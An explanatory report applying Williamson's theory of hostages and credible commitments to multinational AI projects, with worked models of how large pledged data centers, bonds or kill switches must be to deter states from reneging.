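# Mutual Hostages and Shared Data Centers as Credible Commitments in Joint AI Projects

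## Why promises are not enough in a joint AI project

In a joint AI project, several states build advanced artificial intelligence together, sharing money, staff and machines, instead of each running its own program. Advocates hope such projects will end a dangerous race between states, or let smaller countries afford frontier models, the most capable of their day. Either way, the members rely on one another for a technology that may decide economic and military strength, and some may have to give up the ability to build it alone. Each state therefore needs a reason to think its partners will keep the agreement years later, when they may gain by breaking it. One possible reason comes from the economist Oliver Williamson's work on contracts: each party puts something valuable within the others' reach and loses it if it breaks the agreement.

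### Proposals for joint projects

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Intelsat was the international organization, founded in 1964, that set up the first global satellite communications network. Under the plan, the United States would lead and make the daily decisions, while other countries would have real influence over a small number of important ones. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and mainly argues that such a project is unusually feasible.

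Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose merging two leading laboratories, one American and one Chinese, with both governments channeling their AI investments into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. They argue that nuclear-style disarmament would not work for AI because a country that gave up frontier models would also give up the science, medicine and wealth that come from them.

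*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a third group of states, mid-sized economies, pool computing power, researchers and data. It argues that such a country, acting alone, must either depend on American or Chinese systems that the supplier can restrict, or limit its use of them and fall behind. Policy institutes have since taken up the theme. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) assumes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to advance such cooperation.

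No joint project yet trains frontier models for states that have closed their own programs. The closest may be the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on December 2, 2026. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, it will be a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion to start, including €800 million over five years from private partners. The legal body behind it still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI requires much less of its members than the proposals above might. They will keep supporting their own AI companies, and the laboratory is to practice open science,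 so any one member will have less to withhold from the others.

### Compute and model weights

The two ingredients of AI that matter most for control are compute and model weights. Compute is the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, along with the data centers that house them. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training is the long calculation that sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

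Model weights are a computer file that can be copied at almost no cost. Goldstein and Salib point out that one country's use of a model does not hinder another's, so a leader could let a laggard catch up instantly by sharing the file. But the file is useless without chips to run it. A state with a perfect copy but 10,000 times less compute than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies, so Goldstein and Salib also propose splitting inference compute roughly equally.

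Training favors a few very large sites because it takes a massive amount of compute in one place. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty do, while inference costs rise with the number of users and can be spread across many countries. Abecassis and colleagues cite projections that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They estimate that in October 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American total was equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard high-end chip, compared with 79,000 for the other six G7 countries together.

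EFAI's members plan to contribute 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is roughly a hundredth of the American figure, though chips differ too much for an exact comparison.

Even a project with many members is likely to train its models in only a few places, each subject to the laws and police of the state it is in. Copies of the weights will be stored there too. Members with an equal vote may still have no data center on their own territory.

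### The commitment problem

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to build AI together and share the results equally. Most of the project's compute is in A. B stops its own frontier work under the agreement. Its best researchers move to the joint laboratory or to private employers, its chips go into the common pool, and its ministries plan around the shared model.

At first A needs B's money, engineers and chips, and treats it well. Once the project succeeds, the weights are on machines in A and already incorporate everything B contributed. A can then demand a larger share of the inference compute, give B new models six months late, attach political conditions to access, or shut B out altogether. Any of these would be reneging, which means breaking the joint agreement for one's own gain. B can object, but its leverage depends on its alternatives, and it gave up most of those when it joined.

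Restarting a national program would take years, and money and chips may not be enough. Abecassis and colleagues cite Meta, which in their judgment had abundant compute and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it had too few leading researchers. The lead A builds in the meantime may make reneging even more tempting.

Economists of contracts call this kind of exploitation *hold-up*. It arises when one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a relationship than outside it, and the other party uses that fact to rewrite the terms. Suppose, for illustration, that B puts $10 billion into the project in return for a promised share worth $16 billion. Once B has spent the money, its best alternative to staying in the project is worth $3 billion. A can then cut B's share to just over $3 billion, and B will still stay because leaving is worse. B ends up almost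 $7 billion poorer than if it had never joined. If B's government foresees this, it refuses to join, and A loses a partner it wanted. A would therefore gain from being able to bind itself to the original terms. A sincere promise is not enough, because the government that decides whether to keep it may not be the one that made it, and will in any case face different temptations.

How badly B fares if A shuts it out depends on its fallback. Some developers publish their model weights, so B could run one of those models instead. When Abecassis and colleagues wrote, some open models trailed the closed frontier by only about three months in certain capabilities. They doubt this will last, because they expect that as models become more dangerous, security agencies in the leading states will press developers not to publish them. B would also need its own compute to run an open model at scale, and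 it may have put that compute into the pool.

Goldstein and Salib see a related problem with a simple agreement between the United States and China to share their models. Either side could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. They propose a joint laboratory instead, since a country with access to the world's best laboratory knows that it is at the frontier. This deals with secrecy as long as the laboratory stays ahead of everything outside it, but it does much less to prevent hold-up. Equal access to the laboratory and an equal split of inference compute are themselves promises, and a country that has merged its best laboratory into the joint one is in a poor position if the other side breaks them.

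The history of Intelsat is somewhat more encouraging. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guaranteed floor of 50.5%. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized they lacked the technology and accepted the best deal they could get. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate later. It kept that promise, and from 1973 the new agreements capped its vote at 40% and ended the American company's management of the system.

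A dominant partner thus kept a promise that reduced its power. But it also had its own reasons to keep its partners content. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system on other countries would have spoiled, and the network needed ground stations on foreign soil. American interest in the arrangement faded after the Cold War, and Intelsat was privatized in 2001. The case supports the view that states keep such bargains while it suits them, but it is weak evidence that they would do so with a technology that would give far greater power to whoever broke the deal.

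### Courts, reputation and repeated dealing

Firms often face hold-up but still sign long contracts, partly because a court can order a cheating firm to pay, and officials can seize money from its bank account if it refuses. States have no comparable authority above them. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it relies on the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto, to enforce its judgments. In 1986 the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States, which then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. The courts of the state that hosts the data centers are little help either, since its legislature can change the law they apply.

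Reputation gives a firm a reason to keep its promises because its customers can go elsewhere. A state that controls much of the world's compute has less to fear, since the partners it has cheated may have nowhere better to go. Onlookers may also disagree about whether it cheated, because a government that cuts off a partner will probably cite national security, and the evidence will probably be secret.

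Repeated dealing discourages cheating because a cheater can lose future business. If a partnership brings A $5 billion a year indefinitely, and A discounts the future at 10% a year, that income is worth $50 billion today. If cheating would end the partnership, A has reason to resist any one-time gain smaller than $50 billion. This assumes A will still need the partnership. If sole control of the AI would let A earn the same $5 billion a year alone, A loses nothing by cheating, and the deterrent disappears. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner could impose its will on all other states. A partner that expects to gain such a lead has little reason to care about losing future business.

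### The access cut-off of June 2026

Foreign users of American AI learned in June 2026 how quickly access can end. On June 12, the AI company Anthropic received a US government order covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

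The Commerce Department's order did not specify the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials had told Anthropic they knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The order covered British nationals even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

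The department lifted the controls on June 30. It had already restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American cybersecurity firms (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions. Lutnick also said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch".

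The foreign users were customers with no treaty, so this was not a breach of a joint project. They lost two models for under three weeks and could use others in the meantime. The government's stated motive was security, not gain. Still, the episode bears on B's position in two ways. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and could not, so a friendly laboratory is no protection against the state that governs it. The foreign users' governments also had no part in the settlement, which the Commerce Department and an American company agreed on between themselves.

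*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, proposes that Europe respond by hosting enough data centers that cutting it off would also harm its partners, making the dependence mutual. The brief argues that Europe probably cannot build its own frontier models in time to matter for current policy. It describes the cut-off as one of non-US users, when Americans lost access too, but this omission does not affect its main point.

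### Credible commitments and hostages

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. One way to create that interest is to pledge a hostage, an asset that its owner stands to lose if it breaks the promise, whether another party takes, disables or destroys it. The state that pledges the asset is the poster, and the one able to take or destroy it is the holder. In the example above, A could gain up to $13 billion by squeezing B. If A would lose a $15 billion asset held by B as a result, A does better by keeping its word, and B can join without expecting to be squeezed. When each side posts a hostage to the other, the hostages are mutual.

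In AI a hostage could take several forms:

- A member builds data centers on a partner's territory, where the host state could seize them or cut their power. The Intelsat-style plan also includes terms on where data centers should stand.
- The members install kill switches, devices that let a designated party shut down a data center or its chips.
- They divide the model weights, so that no member can run the shared model without the parts the others hold.
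- Each member pledges a sum of money, called a bond, and may place it in escrow with an independent third party that releases it or pays it out under agreed conditions.
- A state leaves its data centers where a rival could destroy them, by sabotage or by missile. If each side is exposed in this way and neither can prevent the damage, the two are in a condition of mutual vulnerability.

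## Williamson's theory of hostages and collateral

### Schelling on binding oneself

Before Williamson, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows its value to him, so simply refusing to pay more would not be convincing. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. The seller sees this and has to settle for $16,000.

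The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the seller can bring everyone with a stake into the negotiation, the bet makes no difference. A pledge held by a third party is therefore reliable only to the extent that the third party is unwilling to make a deal.

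The house buyer binds himself to get more out of the other side, but people also bind themselves to reassure it. Schelling treats this second use more briefly, under the heading of promises. He notes that a corporation benefits from the legal "right" to be sued, because few would lend to a firm they could not take to court. Where no court can help, the parties need some other penalty for breaking a promise. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. To make the promise believable, the prisoner might confess to something that exposes him to blackmail, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper, so that his secret serves as a hostage.

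Schelling mentions literal hostages only in a footnote, where he notes that people exchanged them in an earlier age. The footnote follows his remark that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless.

Schelling also suggests dividing a promise into small parts. Two donors who each agree to give $1 million if the other does can pay in installments, so that neither ever risks more than one installment. Like any repeated dealing, this works only while the remaining installments are worth more than what a donor could gain by cheating now.

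### Commitments and threats

Williamson published his theory of hostages in the *American Economic Review* in 1983 and developed it in two chapters of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), where he complains that economists had studied credible threats much more than credible commitments. Both usually involve investments that are hard to undo and specialized to one purpose. Partners make commitments, usually reciprocal ones, to support an exchange or an alliance, while a party makes a threat to gain an advantage over a rival. For example, a supplier that builds a plant to serve one customer commits itself to that customer, while a firm that builds a plant to scare off a new competitor makes a threat.

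Williamson argues that commitments generally make exchange more efficient, while investments meant to preempt a rival commonly harm society. He concedes that alliances complicate this, because suppliers may bind themselves to one another at their customers' expense. A joint AI project that binds its members tightly could look like a threat to states outside it.

Writers on security tend to treat threats and promises together. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, calls both "conditional strategic moves" and lists three ways to make them credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, manipulating risk, and changing future payoffs, as a hostage does.

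### The model

Williamson's model has a buyer, a seller and two periods. In the first period the buyer places an order and the seller prepares to fill it. In the second, the buyer learns how much it values the product, then takes delivery or cancels.

The seller can use general-purpose equipment, which keeps its full value if the buyer cancels, or specialized equipment, which costs less to run but has little value for anything else. Williamson writes *k* for the part of the specialized investment that the seller cannot recover, *v₁* for the running cost with general equipment and *v₂* for the running cost with specialized equipment. A seller with specialized equipment that does not produce saves the running cost but still loses *k*. The interesting case is where *k* + *v₂* is less than *v₁*.

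The product's value to the buyer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Williamson's benchmark is a single firm that owns both sides of the deal and produces whenever the product is worth more than the running cost *v*. That happens with probability 1 − *v*, and the average gain when it does is (1 − *v*)/2. The firm's expected gain is therefore (1 − *v₁*)²/2 with general equipment and (1 − *v₂*)²/2 − *k* with specialized equipment, and it chooses the equipment with the larger expected gain. Suppose that is the specialized equipment.

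Two separate firms can easily match this result if the equipment is portable, like the dies used to shape metal parts. The buyer owns the dies, lends them to the cheapest seller, and takes them back if the two have a dispute. Hostages matter when the investment is a fixed plant, workforce skills, or capacity the seller built for one large customer.

Without a hostage, the seller is paid only if the buyer takes delivery. To break even, it has to recover *k* from delivered orders alone, so it charges a price *p* that satisfies *p* = *v₂* + *k*/(1 − *p*). Because this price is well above the running cost, *v₂*, the buyer cancels many orders for products that are worth more than *v₂*.

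Now suppose the buyer posts a hostage that is worth *h* to it. If the buyer cancels, it loses *h* and the seller gets *αh*, where *α* is the fraction of the hostage's value that the seller can realize. The buyer therefore takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than *m* = *p* − *h*. The seller's break-even price becomes *p* = *v₂* + (*k* − *mαh*)/(1 − *m*). If *h* = *k* and *α* = 1, then *p* = *v₂* + *k* and *m* = *v₂*, so the buyer takes delivery exactly when the single firm would have produced. Williamson's central result is that the buyer makes the efficient choice if the hostage is worth as much to the buyer as the seller's exposed investment and the seller can realize the hostage's full value.

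An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the product may be worth anything from $0 to $100 million, the running cost is $60 million with general equipment and $20 million with specialized equipment, and *k* is $15 million. The seller breaks even on average in every row of the table, so the buyer gets the whole gain.

| Arrangement | Price | How often the buyer takes delivery | Buyer's expected gain |
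|---|---|---|---|
| General equipment | $60 million | 40% | $8 million |
| Specialized equipment, no hostage | $50 million | 50% | $12.5 million |
| Specialized equipment, $15 million hostage of full value to the seller | $35 million | 80% | $17 million |
| Specialized equipment, $15 million hostage of no value to the seller | $40 million | 75% | $13.1 million |

Suppose the buyer has posted the hostage in the third row, and the product turns out to be worth only $25 million. The buyer still pays $35 million, because losing $10 million is better than losing the $15 million hostage. It may then regret the contract, but without the hostage it would have had to agree to pay $50 million. Williamson concludes that one should judge a contract as a whole, including the bargain that came before it, and that a buyer cannot expect both a low price and no hostage.

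Williamson argues that parties may want to post hostages themselves, so hostages are not simply something the strong extract from the weak. For example, independent shops might each buy the right to use a brand in their own territory. Once their customers start to travel, a shop that lets quality slip saves money while the damage to the brand falls mostly on the others. Williamson argues that the shops themselves would then want to hire an inspector and have every member post a hostage. The states in a project with many members could want the same arrangement.

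In the earlier example of two states, B resembles the seller, because it has put its own AI program into the joint one, and A resembles the buyer, who may walk away. But in Williamson's model the buyer should cancel when the product is worth less than the $20 million it costs to make. The buyer then gives up the hostage, the seller recovers its investment and nobody is wronged. The hostage works as a price for leaving, and it can be too high. A $30 million hostage would make the buyer accept products worth as little as about $4 million. States in a joint project, by contrast, would mostly want a hostage to prevent reneging altogether, though they might want to let a member withdraw for a good reason, such as a belief that the project has become dangerous.

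### The king's daughters

Williamson thinks money has a serious drawback as a hostage, although it is ideal in his model because the seller can realize all of its value. A seller that profits from a cancellation may try to cause one, for instance by withholding information or help while keeping to the letter of the contract. It may also have invested less than it said, so that the agreed bond is worth more than its real loss. The danger grows if the seller could use its specialized equipment to enter the buyer's own market after taking the hostage. Even an honest seller can use its position to haggle over gaps in the contract, since no complex contract covers everything. A buyer that foresees these problems will demand better terms before it posts a hostage.

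Williamson gives the example of a king who cherishes two daughters equally and has to offer one as a hostage. He writes that the king should offer "the ugly one". Losing either daughter would hurt the king just as much, so either is equally good proof of his intentions, but the holder has less reason to keep the ugly one on a pretext. More generally, the hostage least likely to be wrongfully seized is one that the party offering it values highly and the holder has little use for.

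Williamson gives this advice for screening, where the seller only wants to tell reliable buyers from unreliable ones and hardly expects cancellations. If cancellations are a real risk, a seller holding a hostage it cannot use is not compensated for them, so it charges more. In the last row of the table, the buyer's expected gain falls to $13.1 million, only slightly more than with no hostage. States face the same trade-off. A data center that a partner can switch off but not operate resembles the ugly daughter. One that the partner can take over and run is more like money, because it would compensate the partner better but also give it more reason to seize the data center.

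### Oil companies as each other's hostages

Two firms can also give each other hostages without handing anything over. Suppose each builds capacity to supply the other, on the understanding that if one stops buying, so will the other. A firm that breaks the deal is left with equipment it cannot use well elsewhere. Williamson points out that each firm keeps its own plant if the contract ends early, so neither holds anything of the other's that it could seize.

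In Williamson's example, the price is 2, the running cost is 1, and the product turns out to be worth 4, slightly less than 2, or nothing. In one-way trade, the buyer takes delivery only when the product is worth 4. It refuses at slightly less than 2, even though the product is worth almost twice what it costs to make. In two-way trade, a buyer that refuses also loses its own sale to the other firm, on which it earns 1. It therefore takes delivery at slightly less than 2 and still refuses when the product is worth nothing, as it should. This assumes that the two firms' markets rise and fall together. If one market collapses while the other booms, the firms will disagree about whether to go on.

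Williamson's main real-world example is the exchange of petroleum products between rival companies in Canada. Under a 1963 agreement, Imperial supplied Shell in the Maritime provinces and Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. A 1981 Canadian government study treated such exchanges as a way to restrict competition. It cited company documents suggesting that a firm had to pay an "entry fee" (an "ante" in a Gulf document), by investing in refineries or distribution, before the others would supply it on good terms.

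To Williamson, the ante looks like a hostage. Large refineries are cheaper per barrel, so it makes little sense for every company to build one in every region. But a company that builds extra capacity to supply a rival will suffer if the rival stops buying. A rival with a similar plant at risk elsewhere is a safer customer. Shell itself wrote that it had invested in Montreal and "by exchange invested in the Maritimes". Williamson notes that one-way sales would save just as much on shipping costs as these exchanges do, although those savings are the usual defense of the exchanges. AI training has similar economies of scale.

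The companies also worried that one of them might outgrow the arrangement. By 1972 Imperial thought Shell was expanding too fast in the Maritimes, and it renewed the agreement only after adding a price penalty for growth above normal rates. Shell also could not generally buy from third parties there. Williamson suggests that such terms kept the two firms equally exposed, because a company that grew large enough to build its own plant could drop the exchange.

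Williamson admits that the same terms could have served to divide the market, and that an exchange may be both efficient and anticompetitive. He says the efficiency reading is more plausible when the exchange is long-term, takes up a large share of a plant's capacity and involves large economies of scale. He does not measure whether the Canadian exchanges met those conditions, and the documents are consistent with both mutual hostages and collusion.

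### Deterring, compensating and signaling

The sociologists Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie and the psychologist Gideon Keren later studied hostages with game theory and experiments. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) surveys this work, starting from the Trust Game. In this game, one player, the trustor, decides whether to trust the other, the trustee. If the trustee honors that trust, both end up better off than with no deal. Abusing it benefits the trustee even more but leaves the trustor worse off than with no deal. A trustor that expects a selfish trustee to abuse its trust will therefore refuse the deal, and both miss the gains they would have made had trust been given and honored.

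In the Hostage Game, the trustee can post a hostage before the trustor decides whether to trust it. The trustee loses the hostage if and only if the trustor trusts it and it abuses that trust. If the hostage is worth more to the trustee than the extra gain from abuse, both players do best by cooperating. This outcome is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which means that no player could gain by departing from its plan at any stage, including stages that are never reached. The threats and promises in the plan are therefore believable.

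In this simple game, the hostage only deters abuse, by making it unprofitable for the trustee. Raub describes two other functions. A hostage can compensate the trustor if the trustor receives something of value when the hostage is forfeited. It can also signal that the trustee is unlikely to abuse trust, if trustees who intend to behave well, or who have no chance to misbehave, can post it more easily than others.

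Raub's example is an employer deciding whether to train a new employee, who might then leave for a better offer. A contract that makes the employee repay part of the training costs deters leaving and compensates the employer. If the employee instead buys a house near the office, leaving becomes expensive, but the employer gets nothing from the house. The employer can still learn something from the purchase, since a person who expects an offer from a distant city has more to lose by buying. A state that posts a hostage might likewise show that it has no secret plan to proceed alone, provided that such a plan would have given it more to lose by posting the hostage.

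Raub also describes a more realistic model in which things can go wrong by bad luck, and the trustee then loses its hostage even though it behaved well. In this model, the trustor will require compensation if bad luck is likely enough, because deterrence cannot prevent accidents. The hostage also must not be too valuable, or a well-meaning trustee will refuse to post it. The simple model has no such limit, because a trustee certain to get its hostage back would pledge anything. The more realistic model is a better guide for an AI project with imperfect monitoring, where a false alarm could look like cheating.

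Two sets of experiments tested the theory. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, derived predictions from a game-theoretic model and tested them in several experiments. The results supported subgame perfect equilibrium as a description of behavior, and also *maximin* strategies, in which a player chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, set out the conditions under which hostages should promote cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting although both would be better off if neither did. They then ran several experiments to see how well the theory described actual choices.

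Summarizing these and later experiments, Raub reports that compensation strongly increased trust and cooperation. Under the simplest version of the theory, compensation should not matter to the trustor if the hostage is large enough to prevent abuse, because the trustor would never collect it. Maximin thinking may explain the result, since compensation improves the trustor's worst outcome. If governments think the same way, they may prefer a hostage they could use over one whose loss would only hurt the other side, even though the usable one is more tempting to seize.

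The experiments provide much less evidence about how holders would behave. In Raub's models, only the trustee can misbehave, and Raub lists wrongful seizure by the holder as a problem for further research. In an experiment, the experimenter decides when a player forfeits a hostage and carries out the decision, but nobody does this for states.

### Who loses what, and when

Hostages are easy to confuse with other things that make a promise look serious. The table distinguishes them by what the promiser loses and when.

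| | What the promiser loses | When it loses it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage | The pledged asset, or the use of it | When it reneges | The holder, or nobody if the asset is disabled or destroyed |
| Bond | The pledged sum of money | When it reneges | Whoever the agreement names |
| Collateral | As much of the pledged asset as covers a debt | When it fails to pay, for whatever reason | The lender |
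| Sunk cost | Money it has already spent | Before it decides whether to keep the promise | Nobody, as far as the promise is concerned |
| Reputation | Future deals and goodwill | When others learn that it reneged, and believe it | Nobody directly |

Collateral mainly compensates, and a borrower can lose it through bad luck without having cheated anyone.

B's $10 billion contribution to the joint project is a sunk cost. B cannot get the money back by staying, so the spending itself gives it no reason to stay, even though it may look like proof of loyalty. Any future benefit that B would lose by leaving can hold it in place. The oil companies' plants were hostages in this sense because, although the cost of building them was sunk, part of their remaining value depended on the exchange. An investment binds a state to the extent that the state would lose more in the future by reneging than by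 keeping its word.

Reputation differs from a hostage because no one holds it. Schelling says that pledging one's reputation is sometimes the only way to commit oneself, but that such a pledge needs publicity. If the promise or the outcome is secret, onlookers cannot judge whether the promise was kept.

### Differences between firms and states

Williamson thinks that other economists and lawyers expect too much of courts. He argues that firms settle most of their disputes themselves, and his model leaves courts out, though he describes this as a useful fiction. Real firms can go to court as a last resort, which protects them from flagrant abuses of the "might is right" kind. States cannot count on that protection, so a model without courts describes them much more accurately. If a state wrongly keeps a data center, its partner may only be able to retaliate, whereas a firm could sue over a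 wrongly kept bond.

Lacker (1989), in *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, spells out what economists usually assume a court provides. In his model, only the court can force anyone to hand over goods. It can discover all the relevant facts, and it follows the parties' written instructions automatically, for a fee. If both parties can observe the facts, the prospect of a lawsuit is enough and they never need to use the court. But the fee still limits what they can promise. A debtor can safely hold back any amount smaller than the fee, because the creditor would lose money by suing. For a state, enforcement could be far more burdensome than a legal fee, and a partner might get away with breaches that are large in absolute terms but too small to be worth a confrontation.

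Williamson's model also depends on many qualified sellers competing for the order at the outset, which keeps the price down to the break-even level. Buyers may find it hard to check how much a seller has invested, but he says this is not a serious problem if sellers compete and fly-by-night firms can be ruled out. Very few states can offer large amounts of advanced compute, so who posts a hostage, and how valuable it is, may depend more on bargaining power than on whose investment needs protection.

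Firms can also merge when a contract becomes too hazardous. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson says that partners tend to abandon the spirit of cooperation when a disturbance raises the stakes, and that putting both under one management becomes the better choice as they grow more dependent on each other. A breakthrough in AI would be such a disturbance, but the option Williamson favors for the hardest cases is mostly closed to states. Although they can merge their AI laboratories, each will keep its own government, army and police.

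Finally, the seller in Williamson's model can always tell when the buyer has cancelled, but a state might renege in secret, for instance by training a better model on hidden chips. Schelling noted that people often cannot observe whether someone has kept a promise, and may then have to base the bargain on something they can observe. A buyer of votes, for example, may have to tie payment to the candidate's winning, since he cannot see how anyone voted. AI partners could similarly agree that a state forfeits its hostage if inspectors find undeclared chips. This rule would be easier to apply than a ban on secret training, but it could also punish a state whose records were merely wrong.

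## How much must be pledged, and when the holder is tempted to keep it

In the earlier example of states A and B, a $15 billion hostage was enough to stop A from taking $13 billion, because A was sure to lose the hostage if it reneged. Williamson's model likewise assumes that a buyer who cancels is sure to lose the hostage. But B may not notice that A has reneged, or may notice and do nothing. B may also keep the hostage when A has done nothing wrong. The conditions derived below allow for both problems. They are an original illustration with invented numbers, although parts resemble published models.

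### Deterring the poster

Let *G* be what A would gain by reneging, compared with staying in the project. Let *H* be what A would lose if it forfeited its hostage, and let *q* be the chance that someone detects the breach and carries out the forfeiture. Reneging then costs A *qH* on average. If A cares only about average gains and losses, it keeps the agreement when

*qH* ≥ *G*, which is the same as *H* ≥ *G*/*q*.

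If *G* is $60 billion and *q* is 0.6, the hostage must be worth at least $100 billion to A. A hostage worth $80 billion would be too small, even though it exceeds the gain, because A would expect to lose only $48 billion.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) derive the same condition for AI, assuming forfeiture is certain. In their model, A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and B must decide whether to start a war to prevent it. A may be restrained or aggressive, and B cannot tell which. A can accept a penalty that it will suffer only if it later exploits its lead. B can safely hold back if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive A's gain from exploiting the lead. In the basic version of the model, even an aggressive A would rather accept the penalty than be attacked, so A's willingness to accept it reveals nothing about A's intentions, and B can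 rely only on the penalty's size.

A's government may also change. If the hostage would restrain the present government but not an aggressive successor, B has to consider how likely such a successor is. Patell and Guest calculate that B should hold back only if that chance is no greater than the harm war would do to B divided by the harm of being dominated. If domination would be five times as bad as war, B should accept a risk of at most 20%. It is safer to base *H* on the *G* of the most aggressive government A is likely to have.

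Economists use similar arithmetic for fines. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain that the ideal fine is often the harm divided by the chance of catching the offender. If A's reneging would cost B $30 billion and *q* is 0.6, that rule gives a fine of $50 billion. A would still renege, since it would gain $60 billion and pay $30 billion on average. The rule is meant to allow acts whose gains exceed the harm they cause, much as Williamson's buyer should sometimes cancel. States that want to prevent reneging altogether have to base the size of the hostage on A's gain, even when B's loss is smaller.

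Polinsky and Shavell also describe the economist Gary Becker's argument that the state can save money by raising fines and spending less on detection. By the same reasoning, if *q* fell to 0.3, A could compensate by pledging $200 billion. But a larger hostage may tempt its holder more, and A loses more if B takes it by mistake.

B also has to estimate *H* and *G*, and A has reason to exaggerate *H* and understate *G*. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives an example from Norse myth. The wolf Fenrir lets the gods tie him up only after the god Tyr puts a hand in his mouth as a pledge that they will release him. The gods leave him bound, and Fenrir bites off the hand. The pledge failed because he had underestimated how much the gods wanted him bound.

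### Keeping the hostage safe from its holder

B must also decide whether to take the hostage. Let *W* be what the hostage is worth to B and *C* be what continued cooperation is worth to B. If taking the hostage would end the project and B would lose nothing else, B won't take it when *W* is less than *C*. For example, if cooperation is worth $70 billion to B, B would take a hostage worth $90 billion to it but not one worth $50 billion.

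This condition does not depend on the pledge's value to A. A data center could be worth $100 billion to A but only $50 billion to B, perhaps because B lacks the engineers or software to run it well. Pledging it would deter A without tempting B to keep it. Cash is worth the same to both, so no cash pledge would work in this example, because deterring A would take at least $100 billion and B would keep anything above $70 billion. Raising *q* to about 0.86 would help, since a $70 billion pledge would then be just enough to deter A.

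*W* can be high even if B cannot use the hostage. When the partners are also rivals, B may benefit because losing the hostage weakens A. Destroying a data center that supports A's armed forces might be worth $80 billion to B, so the data center would not be safe in B's hands. The advice to pledge something the holder has little use for therefore works better between friendly states than between the United States and China.

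*C* can also fall near the end of a project, when B may already have most of what it joined for. If the remaining cooperation is worth only $40 billion to B, it will be tempted to keep the $50 billion hostage that was safe at the start. A could ask for part of its hostage back as the project goes on, but only if its own temptation to defect is also falling.

### When each side holds the other's assets

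Williamson warned that whoever holds money as a pledge is tempted to keep it. In Friedman's example of a rice sale, a seller who holds the buyer's deposit has a reason to keep it and sell the rice to someone else, and a buyer who holds the seller's deposit has a reason to refuse the rice and keep the deposit.

The same thing can happen with data centers. Suppose B has assets on A's territory that A can keep if it reneges. If A values them at $90 billion, its total temptation rises from $60 billion to $150 billion. With *q* still at 0.6, A's hostage must now be worth $250 billion to A instead of $100 billion. For B not to be tempted to keep it, the hostage must be worth less than $70 billion to B, or 28% of its value to A.

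If both sides raise their pledges together, the pledges may never be large enough to deter reneging. Suppose each side's assets are worth *H* to their owner and the holder can capture a share *s* of that value. A then gains *G* + *sH* by reneging, so deterrence requires (*q* − *s*)*H* ≥ *G*. The table uses the same *G* and *q* as before.

| Share of the assets' value the holder can capture | Smallest pledge by each side that deters A |
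|---|---|
| None | $100 billion |
| 30% | $200 billion |
| 50% | $600 billion |
| 60% or more | No amount is enough |

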